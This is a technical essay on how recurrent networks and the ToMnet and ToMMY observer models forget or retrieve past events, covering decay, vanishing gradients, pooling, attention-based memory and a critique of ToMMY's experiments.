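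Other designs replace exponential decay with a slower kind. In *Slower is Better*, Chien, Turek and colleagues (2021) built a forget gate whose decay follows a power law. After 1,000 steps, a weight that falls as 1/k is still 0.001, while one that falls as 0.95^k is about 5 × 10^-23. Mahto and colleagues get a similar curve from ordinary LSTM cells by giving the cells many different forgetting times, most below 20 steps and a few in the thousands.

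Newer recurrent models also favour recent inputs. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that in a broad family of these models, including the language model Mamba, an input's influence on the output falls at least exponentially with distance. They also had several models classify 1,024-pixel images, fed in one pixel at a time. Replacing the last 32 pixels with noise cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Replacing the first 32 cut it only to 66%. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the start than at the end.

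The oldest inputs are not always lost first, however. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports that a model from the same general family, tested on whether an item had appeared in a list, was most accurate for items at the beginning. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found better recall for the end of a sequence than for the middle. These results are compatible with the theorem, which sets an upper limit on an input's influence. That limit falls with distance, but when the multipliers are very close to one, it barely falls over a short list, and other features of the network can determine which items are retained.

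### Why training may not correct the decay

A network could learn to retain an early event through training, but the error signal used to correct its weights shrinks as it passes back through the steps to that event. This problem is called vanishing gradients. In the one-number network, the signal shrinks by a factor of λ^k, the same factor by which the memory decays. Vanishing gradients therefore keep the network from learning to counter the decay that weakens its memory when it runs.

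Sepp Hochreiter described the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analysed it for a single unit in 1994. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio extended the proof to networks of any size in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012). At each step back, the signal is multiplied by the recurrent weights and by the slope of the function that keeps each unit's output within a fixed range. This slope is at most 1/4 for the sigmoid function and at most 1 for the hyperbolic tangent. If the weights can only stretch a signal by a factor of less than 4 with the sigmoid, or less than 1 with the hyperbolic tangent, each step multiplies the signal by at most some η below 1, so at most η^k of it remains after k steps. With η = 0.5, less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the signal remains after 50 steps.

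More training data is a poor remedy, because a network's reach depends much more on how the signal decays with distance than on the size of the training set. In *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2025) asks how many training sequences a network needs before the signal from k steps back stands out from the noise. If the signal falls as λ^k and the noise is well behaved, the number grows as λ^(−2k). At λ = 0.95, doubling the data extends the network's reach by less than seven steps, and going from 50 steps to 100 takes about 169 times as much data. When the noise includes occasional very large values, as it often does in training, doubling the data gains even less. If the signal instead falls as 1/k and the noise is well behaved, doubling the distance takes only four times the data.

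Later work showed that recurrent networks can avoid much of this. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) removes the squashing function from the recurrent step, which leaves a set of separate multipliers like λ, and puts the nonlinear processing between layers. It sets each multiplier's size to exp(−exp(ν)), which is below one for any learned value of ν, so the multipliers can start very close to one without the state growing uncontrollably later in training. At 0.99995, 45% of an input survives 16,000 steps. The design also scales down the inputs to offset the 1/(1 − λ²) growth in noise. The network scored 94% on PathX, a yes/no task with sequences of about 16,000 steps, on which older recurrent designs had done no better than guessing.

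Long memories remain hard to train. Zucchet and Orvieto found that a small change in λ moves the state about 11 times as much at λ = 0.99 as at 0.95, because the same multiplier acts at every step and its effects accumulate. Training can therefore overshoot even when gradients neither vanish nor explode. LSTMs and the newer linear designs both reduce this sensitivity. Li and E (2020) showed in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* that, for simple linear networks, the number of units required and the difficulty of training both rise exponentially with the length of memory the task requires.

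Vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain much of what ToMnet forgets, because its episodes were far shorter than the gaps LSTMs can learn to bridge. Adding more past episodes doesn't make the gradients vanish either. ToMnet sums the episode vectors, so the gradient reaches each one without passing through the others.

### One episode among many

Adding up the episodes creates a different problem, because a rare event's share of the total shrinks as episodes accumulate. Suppose an actor once did something unusual, such as turning back when an object moved, and the character net records this by adding 1 to one coordinate of that episode's vector. In an average over N episodes, the event contributes 1/N to that coordinate, which is 0.25 for four episodes, 0.01 for 100 and 0.002 for 500.

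ToMnet usually sums the episode embeddings, so the event keeps its full size of one, but the combined variation of the other episodes grows. If each of them varies by about 0.5 on the same coordinate, their total varies by about 0.9 with four episodes, 5 with 100 and 11 with 500. Averaging over the N episodes divides the event and the variation by the same number, so the event is just as hard to detect as in the sum. In both cases, the event's size relative to the variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

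The signal from a stable trait grows for the same reason. If the actor shows a preference worth one unit in each of 100 episodes, the sum contains a signal of 100 against the same variation of 5. Pooling therefore captures an actor's usual behavior well but preserves one-time events poorly.

Dilution isn't inevitable. If ordinary episodes contribute exactly zero to the coordinate, it becomes a tally of that one kind of event, and a sum preserves the event however many episodes follow. But an eight-number embedding has little room for separate tallies, and the character net must learn in training which events deserve one. (Models whose state is a matrix have more room, though their records can still interfere with one another.)

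The effect was mild in ToMnet's experiments because each actor had at most ten past episodes, so a single episode made up at least a tenth of the total. An observer that follows the same person for a year would find it much harder to retain any single episode.

### Details that seldom matter

Even an encoder with no decay or dilution may drop a rare event, because training rewards it for doing so. Rabinowitz and colleagues train ToMnet to minimise a loss averaged over many actors. For next-action prediction, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability ToMnet gives to the true action.

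Suppose one of 500 predictions depends on where the actor last saw a key. An observer that has forgotten which of ten possible squares it was gives each one a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30. An observer that remembers gives the right square 90%, for a loss of 0.11. Remembering lowers the loss on that prediction by about 2.2.

Suppose the same space in the embedding could hold a slightly better estimate of the actor's general habits, which raises the probability of the true outcome from 48%, ToMnet's typical figure, to 48.3% in all 500 predictions. This lowers the loss by only 0.0062 per prediction, but by 3.1 in total. An encoder with room for only one should keep the habits and drop the key. The key would be the better choice only if it mattered in at least one prediction in about 350.

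A rare detail can still be kept if forgetting it leads to a very bad forecast. If the forgetful observer had given the right square only 1%, remembering would reduce the loss by 4.5 and the key would stay. But the logarithmic loss is so large for confident mistakes that training teaches an observer to hedge when it lacks information, which reduces the value of the missing detail.

The information bottleneck also discourages storing rarely needed facts, because it penalizes stored information even when the embedding has unused dimensions. Suppose the embedding uses one nat to store a fact about every actor. At ToMnet's final penalty rate, this adds at least 0.01 to the loss per prediction. The fact can improve a single prediction by at most one nat on average, and only when it is relevant, so it must be relevant to more than one prediction in 100 for storing it to reduce the overall loss.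 Training would therefore not favor storing a fact that is relevant to only one prediction in 500, even in the dimensions that ToMnet left unused.

Average scores can also hide this loss from researchers. Wang and colleagues note that built-in decay does not worsen language models' usual average score, since most next words depend mainly on recent text. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning* measures the effect using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would give the same uncertainty as the model's prediction. When Mahto and colleagues gave an LSTM a wider range of forgetting times, perplexity on words seen fewer than 100 times in training fell from 2,252 to 2,101 (about 7%). Overall perplexity fell by only 3%, from 61.4 to 59.7, and perplexity on the most common words did not change.

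Sometimes the training task even favours decay. *On Memory* (2025) compares types of memory for world models, networks that predict what an agent will see next. When the next frame depends mostly on the last few, a memory that fades exponentially works well. It would work badly if the same model later had to recall what was in the first room the agent saw.

The direct remedy is to give rare cases more weight in the average. If each case that depends on the key counts ten times, remembering the key saves 22 instead of 2.2, and the encoder should keep it. Nguyen and colleagues took a step in this direction by balancing common and rare actions in ToMMY's training. But someone has to know in advance which rare cases deserve the extra weight.

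### Distant and rare are different

ToMnet's usual design sums over episodes, so it ignores their order. Nguyen and colleagues' statement that ToMnet quickly forgets the far past is therefore wrong for this design if the far past means early episodes.

The statement can be right if the far past means the early part of an episode, because the LSTM has to retain information about those steps until the episode ends. The opening moves of the latest episode are as easily lost as those of the first. One of ToMMY's own tests involves this kind of distance. In it, the actor picks up its preferred ball in the first room and then walks through others.

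Nguyen and colleagues have a stronger case for rare situations, because dilution and the averaged loss both make these easier to forget. The embedding keeps a habit that an actor showed in every old episode, but it can lose a surprising event that happened only once, even in the latest episode.

Rarity and age are easy to confuse because rare events in a continuous stream are usually old as well, so decay weakens their traces most. If an event happens at random once every 500 steps, its latest occurrence is about 500 steps back on average. An event that happens every ten steps keeps renewing its trace, which stays above about 0.6 at λ = 0.95.

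An experimenter can distinguish decay from dilution by adding uneventful material before or after the event. Decay depends only on what comes after the event, while dilution increases equally in either case, because ten earlier episodes reduce the event's share of an average as much as ten later ones do.

| Mechanism | Events at risk | What makes it worse | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay in the recurrent state | Early steps of an episode | More steps after the event | Forget gates near one, a mix of forgetting times, or stored states that the observer can read directly |
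| Vanishing gradients | Events that matter only much later | Longer gaps in the training examples | Stable linear recurrences, or a direct path from the event to the prediction |
| Pooling | Events in few episodes, old or new | More episodes without the event | A separate record of each episode or event |
| Averaged loss | Details that few predictions depend on | More predictions that do not need the detail | Extra weight for rare cases, or a store with room for details of uncertain value |

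Storing each event in a separate record prevents decay and dilution, because later events don't alter the record. It only partly solves the problem of the averaged loss. The encoder no longer has to discard the key to make room for the habits, but the same loss trains the network that searches the records, and a case that comes up once in 500 predictions provides little training in finding the right record.

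## How does a key-value memory store and retrieve an event?

To overcome ToMnet's forgetting, Nguyen and colleagues built ToMMY, an observer that keeps a separate record of every time step in every past episode. Each record has a key for finding it and a value that holds the content to retrieve. For each prediction, ToMMY forms queries from the actor's current episode, compares them with all the keys, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. This method is called attention.

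ToMMY's actors move through a row of rooms, and the observer can see only the room the actor is in because the others are dark. In one task, each actor picks up a ball of its favourite colour in the first room, then passes balls of other colours on its way to a goal in the last. When an actor enters the first room of a new episode, the observer has to predict which ball it will take. It can do this if it finds the moment in a past episode when the actor picked up a ball.

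### Writing the records

ToMMY reads each past episode with two LSTMs. One starts at the first step and the other at the last:

F_t = LSTM₁( [s_t, a_t], F_{t−1} )

B_t = LSTM₂( [s_t, a_t], B_{t+1} )

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the actor's action, and square brackets join vectors end to end. The forward state F_t summarises the episode up to step t, and the backward state B_t summarises it from step t to the end. Each step then becomes a record with

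key k_t = F_t

value v_t = F_t, or v_t = [F_t, B_t]

Nguyen and colleagues call the version with the longer value Bi-ToMMY.

The backward state encodes what happened after a given step. When the actor entered the first room in an old episode, it had not yet touched a ball, so the forward state at that step can't contain its choice. The backward LSTM reads the episode from the end, so its state at that step can include the actor later picking up the red ball. A record can therefore have a key that describes an actor entering a room and a value that includes what the actor did there. The key has to leave out the backward state because the current episode has no later steps from which to compute one. Plain ToMMY stores only forward states, so only its records from the pick-up or later can contain the choice of the red ball, and their keys describe a situation less like the present one.

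Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used the same arrangement earlier for machine translation, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. They stored a forward and a backward state for each word of an English sentence and let the network search these states as it generated the French. A translator needs to know what follows a word as well as what precedes it. For example, "the" becomes "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depending on the next noun.

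Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, used a simpler method for MERLIN, an agent that finds its way around virtual rooms. Each row of MERLIN's memory holds a compressed observation z_t and a discounted sum of the observations that came after it:

[ z_t , (1 − γ) · Σ_{t′>t} γ^(t′−t) · z_{t′} ]

So a row about a landmark can include information about a goal the agent reached soon afterwards. The discount γ fixes how quickly later observations lose weight, whereas a backward LSTM can learn which later events to keep.

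ToMMY's store grows with the history. Four 50-step episodes produce 200 records. If the LSTMs had 64 units each, the forward states alone would contain 12,800 numbers, compared with eight in ToMnet's largest character embedding.

### Choosing the queries

A third LSTM reads the current episode:

h_t = LSTM₃( [e_char, s_t, a_t], h_{t−1} )

The extra input, e_char, is a character embedding. To compute it, ToMMY runs the final forward state of each past episode through a small network and averages the results, whereas ToMnet usually adds them up. LSTM₃ receives the embedding at every step, so the same moves can produce different states for actors with different characters.

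The current episode may already be dozens of steps long, and most of them may have little to do with the next prediction. ToMMY selects ten. It converts the current state of the world into a vector z and compares z with each h_t, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| · |y|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. The ten states with the highest cosines become the queries, q₁ to q₁₀.

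ToMMY also uses these ten states directly in its prediction, alongside what it retrieves with them from past episodes. It can therefore recall something from earlier in the current episode, such as where a key lay when the actor last left a room, if one of the ten states contains that information.

Training can improve this selection only indirectly. A slight change in the cosines usually leaves the same ten states selected, so the loss doesn't change and there is no gradient to correct a bad choice. Training also adjusts the vectors z and h_t through their other uses in the network, but these adjustments don't necessarily make the useful moments rank highest.

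### Reading the memory

Each query q searches the past episodes separately. ToMMY computes the cosine d_j between q and every key k_j, then converts the cosines into weights that add up to one:

w_j = exp(d_j / β) / Σ_i exp(d_i / β)

This conversion is the softmax function, and β is its temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly the weights favour the best match. The search returns the weighted average of the values:

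v̄ = Σ_j w_j · v_j

Suppose the memory holds four moments whose cosines with the query are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the four exponentials add up to about 8,133, and the best match contributes 8,103 of that.

| Stored moment | Cosine | exp(cosine / 0.1) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.3 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the first room | 0.9 | 8,103.1 | 99.63% | 76.8% | 40.1% |
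| Leaving the first room | 0.3 | 20.1 | 0.25% | 10.4% | 22.0% |
| Crossing the middle room | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.09% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| Reaching the goal | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 5.3% | 18.0% |

Suppose one coordinate of the value is 1 in the first record, meaning that the actor went on to take the red ball, and 0 in the other three. At β = 0.1, the search returns 0.996 for that coordinate, almost the stored value. At β = 1, it returns 0.40, which is not much better than the 0.25 that a plain average of the four records would return. A lower temperature makes the search more selective. At β = 0.1, every additional 0.1 of cosine multiplies a record's weight by about 2.7, so the best match, which leads by 0.6, gets 403 times the weight of the runner-up.

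The formula for the weights contains no term for age. If the actor entered the red-ball room in the first of 500 episodes, that record gets the same weight as an identical one from the latest episode. Unlike a trace in a recurrent state, the record does not fade with later steps. It can still lose weight if the memory fills up with other records that match almost as well, whether those are older or newer.

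Attention also gives the error signal a direct path to an old record. The signal that reaches the value v_j through the average is proportional to w_j, however long ago the event happened. It then travels back through the LSTM that produced the record, which is a short distance if the event happened at that step.

The weights that Nguyen and colleagues plot are much flatter than those in the example. In one search, made as the observer watched an actor look for its ball, the weights on individual records run only from about 0.0016 to 0.0026. The largest fell, as they should, around the moment in a past episode when the actor picked up its ball. But if β was 0.1 (the paper gives no value), the ratio of 1.6 between the highest and lowest weights corresponds to a difference in cosine of just 0.05. The search returned an average of many moments, weighted slightly toward the pickup, rather than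 a single event.

### From ten readings to four forecasts

The ten queries return ten vectors, v̄₁ to v̄₁₀. A second stage, which Nguyen and colleagues call re-focusing, decides how much each of them counts. A small network looks at the present, z, together with one of the ten selected moments, q_m, and produces a score δ_m. Another softmax turns the ten scores into weights:

α_m = exp(δ_m / β) / Σ_i exp(δ_i / β)

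Unlike the selection of the ten moments, the re-focusing stage has a gradient, so training can directly adjust it to favour the moments that matter. In two examples from ToMMY's false-belief test, the cosines had spread the weight almost evenly over the current episode, with between 0.0080 and 0.0095 on each step in one example. After re-focusing, the leading moment had roughly a fifth of the weight in one example and a quarter in the other. In the second example, the cosines had also favoured moments in a room irrelevant to the test, and re-focusing shifted weight towards the relevant rooms.

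ToMMY then combines the retrieved vectors and the selected moments into a mental-state embedding:

e_mental = (1/10) · Σ_m α_m · [v̄_m, q_m]

The weights α_m already add up to one, so the factor of 1/10 only makes the result ten times smaller, and later layers can compensate for that. Finally, ToMMY joins this embedding to the last state of the current-episode LSTM before the present step, the character embedding and the present itself:

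e_p = [e_mental, h_{T−1}, e_char, z]

This vector is the "mental posterior" at the present step, T. Four prediction heads (separate output networks) receive it. The first predicts the actor's preference or goal, such as the colour of ball it likes. The second predicts whether the actor intends to find something, go to it or pick it up. The third predicts whether the actor's next action will be to turn left, turn right, move forward or pick something up. The fourth predicts the successor representation at the same three discounts as ToMnet.

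Training minimises the sum of four losses:

L = L_pref + L_intent + L_action + L_SR

The first three use the same loss as ToMnet's action forecast, −ln p. The fourth compares the true map of visits, SR, with the predicted one, ŜR, at each discount γ and each square s:

L_SR = −Σ_γ Σ_s SR_γ(s) · ln ŜR_γ(s)

This loss is lowest when the two maps are identical, but even then it is usually above zero. If the true shares of three squares are 57%, 29% and 14%, a perfect forecast has a loss of 0.96, and a forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of 0.97.

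The loss has no term for retrieving the right record, so the network has to learn useful keys and queries from the errors in its forecasts. To give rare actions such as pick-ups more weight, some versions of ToMMY train with a replay buffer, a store of training examples sampled so that rare actions appear about as often as common ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this "action-based episodic memory", but it only changes the mix of training examples, and ToMMY does not use it when making predictions.

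### Compressing after the question

What ToMMY retrieves is once again a vector of fixed size. Its length doesn't depend on whether the memory holds 200 records or 200,000, so the prediction heads receive no more numbers about a long history than about a short one. What has changed is the point at which the compression happens. If C stands for compression and P for prediction, the two observers compute

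ToMnet: forecast = P( present, C(past) )

ToMMY: forecast = P( present, C(past, present) )

Unlike ToMnet's vector, which must cover any situation the actor might face, the vector ToMMY retrieves only has to cover the current one. The bound on random access codes still applies to ToMMY's memory as a whole, but the memory can grow to satisfy it.

Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved how large the difference can be. In their task, a model reads N symbols and then a position, and has to output the symbol at that position. Because the position could point to any symbol, a recurrent model's state has to contain them all, which takes at least N/p numbers of p bits each.

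With attention, vectors whose length grows only with the logarithm of N are enough. The proof gives each position a key that is almost perpendicular to all the others, so that a query has a similarity of at least 3/4 with the right key and at most 1/4 with any wrong one. The right record's weight is then at least

exp(3η/4) / ( exp(3η/4) + N · exp(η/4) )

where η does the job of 1/β. For the right record to get three quarters of the weight, η has to be about 21 for 10,000 records and about 30 for a million. The model still keeps N records, so this doesn't make a history any cheaper to store. It shows that each record, and the vector that comes back, can stay small.

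Recurrent models suit some tasks better than lookup does. Bhattamishra and colleagues also studied the task of checking whether a string of brackets with limited nesting depth is balanced. A recurrent model of constant size can do this by updating its state at every bracket, but a model with a single layer of attention has to grow in proportion to the string's length. The answer depends on every bracket in order, so it can't be found by looking up a single record.

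Bahdanau and colleagues compared their searching translator with one that compressed the English sentence into a single vector before writing any French. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, the searching version scored 26.8 and the single-vector version 17.8. The single-vector version got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the searching version did not, even beyond 50 words. One long sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The single-vector version translated this phrase into French meaning "based on his state of health", which keeps the topic of health but loses the reference to his job.

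The order of question and text also matters for a recurrent model. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Just read twice* that a model that reads "When did Galileo move to Florence?" before a biography has to remember only one fact from it, whereas a model that reads the question afterwards must already have remembered every fact. They formalise this as a task in which the model reads two lists of numbers and finds what they have in common. The model must hold the first list in memory while reading the second, so it needs less memory when the shorter list comes first. Their recurrent models did better in that order, especially those with small states.

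If the model discards whatever one question doesn't need, though, knowing it in advance helps only with that question. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-6-luna shorten 300 paragraphs to a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences it judged necessary for one question. This raised its accuracy on that question by 11.4 points compared with deleting sentences at random. On other questions about the same paragraphs, the difference was −0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For example, when the question was whether Pushkin was a published author, the model cut the sentences about what happened to him in 1820.

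The average of −0.4 combines two opposite effects. Later questions that relied on some of the same sentences as the first gained 4.3 points, while those that relied on different sentences lost 2.9. Keeping text for the current question did help with later ones when the material was clinical-trial articles or recordings of AI agents at work.

Attention-based language models face a similar choice when their store of keys and values, the KV cache, grows too large and they have to delete part of it. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, measured how much deletion methods benefit from seeing the question. One widely used method, SnapKV, keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the last 64 tokens. With the question inside those 64 tokens, it scored 13 points higher on average than the best of three trivial rules, such as keeping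 only the beginning and the most recent text. When the question arrived after the deletion, SnapKV scored 7 points lower than the best trivial rule. KeyDiff, a method that ignores the question and keeps entries with unusual keys, had a lead of 18 points in the first case and 17 in the second. (The tests used repetitive filler text, which makes unusual entries easy to spot, and KeyDiff's advantage over its rivals disappeared on natural text.)

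ToMMY doesn't require this choice because it deletes nothing. It compresses the past anew for each prediction and keeps all the records for the next one. However, the search takes more computation as the history grows. With 500 episodes of 50 steps each, every prediction requires comparing ten queries with 25,000 keys, for a total of 250,000 comparisons.

### What ToMMY still compresses in advance

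Every record is an LSTM state that ToMMY computes before the question exists. If the LSTM does not encode the colour of a ball in the corner at step 12, no later query can recover it from that record. The records still have an advantage over a single summary of the episode, because each one captures its own step before the memory of that step fades. As Bahdanau and colleagues note, recurrent networks represent recent inputs best, so a forward and a backward state together describe mainly the words around their position. In a 50-step episode, the record of step 12 is therefore likely to preserve step 12 much better than the final state does. It may contain little about step 45, which has its own record.

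An experiment by Arora and colleagues suggests that records are less useful when a model encodes them before seeing the question. They gave language models the text and question twice in a row, so the models had already seen the question when they read the text the second time. Recurrent models gained about 11 points on average over six tasks. Two transformers gained 9 and 10 points, even though a transformer keeps a record of every token from the first reading. A likely reason is that a transformer computes each record from the preceding text alone, so the first set of records could not reflect the question.

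ToMMY also uses a single retrieval for all four of its forecasts. Its queries depend on the actor's situation but not on which forecast it is making, although the most useful past moments for predicting the actor's next step may differ from those for predicting its favourite colour.

ToMMY also keeps the character embedding, where averaging still dilutes anything the actor did only once. The records preserve such events, so the embedding can specialise in habits that appear in many episodes. But the embedding also feeds the LSTM that produces the queries, so the actor's average behaviour still influences which records ToMMY finds, including those of rare events.

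## Did memory retrieval beat the single vector in the original experiments?

In Nguyen and colleagues' 2023 experiments, ToMMY mostly predicted actors better than ToMnet. It was better at identifying the ball an actor preferred, predicting turns, and predicting where an actor with a false belief would go. The paper gives these scores only as bar charts, without exact values. The searchable memory of past episodes may not explain the improvement, because ToMMY differed from ToMnet in several ways and the hardest test depended mainly on events in the current episode.

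### A world where the lights go out

ToMnet's original observer saw the whole maze at every step, so it never had to remember where an object was. ToMMY's observer sees only the lit room the actor is in. Objects can move in a dark room, and the observer sees the change only when the actor goes back there.

The actor sees even less than the observer, only a square of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 cells in front of it. It follows a fixed search procedure. To find an object, it guesses an arbitrary position in the room, walks there to check, and guesses again if the object isn't there. Once it has seen an object, it believes the object is still in that place until it sees otherwise. Nguyen and colleagues call this a "hypo-actor" because it acts on hypotheses.

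The actor guesses which position to try first, and no observer can know that arbitrary choice in advance, so even a perfect observer would mispredict some of the actor's turns.

### Three rooms and five

In the first set of tests, each actor collects a ball of its favourite colour in the first room and then heads for the last room. Nguyen and colleagues trained the observers on episodes with three rooms, then tested them on new episodes with three or five rooms. The past episodes always had three rooms.

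Nguyen and colleagues compared five observers, training each four times. The observers were ToMnet, ToMMY, Bi-ToMMY, and versions of the last two with a different mix of training examples. The ToMMY versions named the actor's favourite colour more accurately than ToMnet over the course of the episode. Nguyen and colleagues say this is because ToMnet compresses the whole history into one vector, which makes it "struggle to remember details of the long past".

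Lack of space in the vector is unlikely to be the reason, because recording the favourite colour would take less than four bits even if there were ten to choose from. Dilution across episodes is also unlikely, because the actor collects its favourite colour in every episode.

The LSTM that reads each episode is more likely to be the weak point. In ToMnet's original mazes, the episode ended when the actor reached an object, so the LSTM read the most informative step last. In the light-room world, the LSTM has to carry the colour from the first room through all the others before it produces its summary, whereas ToMMY also keeps the state from just after the pick-up. If this explanation is right, ToMMY's advantage came from avoiding the decay of information within an episode.

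Accuracy also measures different abilities in different rooms. While the actor is still looking for its ball in the first room, the observer has to rely mainly on past episodes. Once the actor has picked up the ball, the observer has seen the answer in the current episode and only needs to remember it. The first-room score is therefore the best test of retrieval from past episodes.

The five-room test lengthens the current episode but not the history of past episodes, so it shows whether an observer can handle longer episodes than it saw in training. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the number of past episodes or the position of the informative one among them. Either change would have directly tested the claim that ToMnet forgets the far past.

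ToMMY also predicted actions and intentions better than ToMnet when the actor changed direction to look for an object. Knowing the actor can help at these moments, whereas an actor crossing an empty room will probably keep walking regardless of its favourite colour. Bi-ToMMY improved the action predictions at turns, which fits its design because its records include what an actor did after similar past moments.

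### Did the search find the right moment?

Nguyen and colleagues cite attention weights that peak around a past pick-up as evidence that retrieval works as intended. Their plot covers every search from the start of one episode until the actor picks up its ball at step 45.

But the weights are nearly even. If all the weights in the memory lie within the plot's narrow range, making them exactly equal would require moving at most 12% of the total weight. ToMMY therefore retrieved something close to a plain average of all the stored states.

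A plain average of the stored states is also a single fixed-size vector, and an observer could compute it before knowing the question. It would record the first room better than a summary taken from the LSTM's last state, because the average gives a state from just after the pick-up as much weight as one from the end. Some of ToMMY's advantage could therefore come from averaging over all the steps rather than from the search.

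One plot can't settle this, because later layers can amplify small differences between retrieved vectors. The obvious test would be to run ToMMY with equal weights on every record and measure how much accuracy it loses, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report one.

### Pick-ups needed balanced training

An actor picks up a ball only once per episode and otherwise walks and turns, so pick-ups are rare. ToMMY without balanced training failed to predict them, as did ToMnet. Only the observers that Nguyen and colleagues trained with the balancing replay buffer learned to predict them.

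| Observer | Ordinary training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMnet | Failed on pick-ups | No result |
| ToMMY | Failed on pick-ups | Learned pick-ups |
| Bi-ToMMY | Failed on pick-ups | Learned pick-ups |

Retrieval alone was therefore not enough. It is also unclear whether retrieval was necessary, because there is no result for a ToMnet with balanced training, which might have learned pick-ups just as well.

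Balancing the actions in training can change the observer's prediction without any change to the memory. Suppose one action in 100 is a pick-up, and the actor is 50 times as likely to be facing a ball just before a pick-up as before any other action. When the observer sees the actor facing a ball, the odds of a pick-up are 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%, and moving forward may still be the best guess. If training presents all four actions equally often, the odds become 50 to 3, or about 94%, and the observer predicts a pick-up.

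In this example, 34% is the correct probability, so the balanced observer correctly predicts more pick-ups partly because it overestimates how likely they are. Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss whether their balanced observers predicted pick-ups that didn't happen. Balancing can also help in a more useful way, by giving the network enough examples to learn which situations lead to a pick-up.

The pick-up result concerns an action that is rare but occurs in every episode. None of the experiments tested whether an observer could retrieve something an actor had done in only one of many past episodes, the case where a separate record should help most.

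### The keys that moved in the dark

The harder test involves false beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a person around a building and has to notice when the person is about to act on outdated information. Their version has three rooms, and each episode goes as follows:

1. The actor starts in the key room with a belief about where the keys are. The observer sees the keys too.
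2. The actor walks through the ball room, which contains only distractions.
3. In the box room, the actor finds a box. Its colour determines which key the actor has to fetch.
4. While the actor is away from the key room, the keys may swap places in the dark. Neither the actor nor the observer sees this.
5. The actor returns to the key room. The observer can now see where the keys are, but the actor still believes they are in their old places.

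The observer now has to predict which squares the actor will visit. Suppose the box was red, and the red key has moved from the left side of the room to the right. The actor will head left. An observer that remembers the box but not the key's old position will expect the actor to head right, where the observer can see the key. If it remembers the old positions but not the box, it won't know which key the actor wants.

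The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the predicted map of visits P with the true map Q by measuring how far each is from their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ · (P + Q)

The score is zero for identical maps and one bit for maps with no squares in common. If the actor goes left, an observer that puts all its weight on the right scores one bit, one that divides its weight evenly between the two sides scores 0.31, and one that puts 90% on the left scores 0.05.

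ToMMY and Bi-ToMMY predicted the visits more accurately than ToMnet. After re-focusing, ToMMY gave most weight to the key room and the box room, where the observer had seen the two facts it needed.

This is good evidence that searching stored states helps an observer remember the current episode. It is not evidence about the character embedding, because the observer can learn which key the actor wants and where that key was only from the current episode. Past episodes can show how the actor generally behaves, such as how far it can see. ToMnet has a separate mental-state net for the current episode, so if it lost the key's position, the loss happened in that net.

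The gap in time was also within an LSTM's reach. In the two plotted episodes, the actor returned after about 70 steps and a little over 100, whereas LSTMs can learn to bridge more than 1,000. The result therefore suggests that stored states made the task easier to learn, but not that a recurrent state could never have done it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that "memory facilitates the learning process".

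The score also leaves some doubt about whether ToMMY recognised false beliefs. In testing ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared episodes with and without a swap, and swaps the actor could see with swaps it could not. Nguyen and colleagues give no separate scores for episodes in which the keys moved. If the keys did not move in some test episodes, an observer that remembered only the colour of the box would have predicted those correctly. ToMMY could then have improved its average score by remembering the box better, without modelling the actor's outdated belief.

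Recalling an old belief can be hard even for a model that keeps a full record. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested six older language models on short conversations in which a speaker changes their mind. For example, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models correctly identified the speaker's new belief 64% of the time, but the earlier belief only 28% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 12% on the earlier belief, so it must have systematically favored wrong answers. The models had the whole conversation in their input each time, so they failed to use information that was available to them.

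An earlier paper, *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), found a similar weakness in memory networks. One model had a separate memory for each character in a story. It answered most questions about the characters' beliefs better than a model with one shared memory, but did slightly worse when asked where an object had been at the beginning. All the models in the study failed that question.

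### A larger vector or a network of equal size

Nguyen and colleagues don't compare ToMMY with a ToMnet that has a larger character embedding, or with one that has as many trained weights as ToMMY, and they don't report the size of either network. ToMMY also has several parts that ToMnet lacks, and its stored states let it keep much more information about the past. The experiments therefore show that this version of ToMMY beat this version of ToMnet, but they can't show that ToMnet lost because it used a single vector.

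A larger embedding might not have changed much in the preference task, which requires little information about the actor. It would be more useful to test what each part of ToMMY contributes. For example, testing an observer that searched only the current episode would show whether the records of past episodes matter. If it did as well as ToMMY in the false-belief test, the key-value memory of past episodes would not have contributed to ToMMY's most impressive result.

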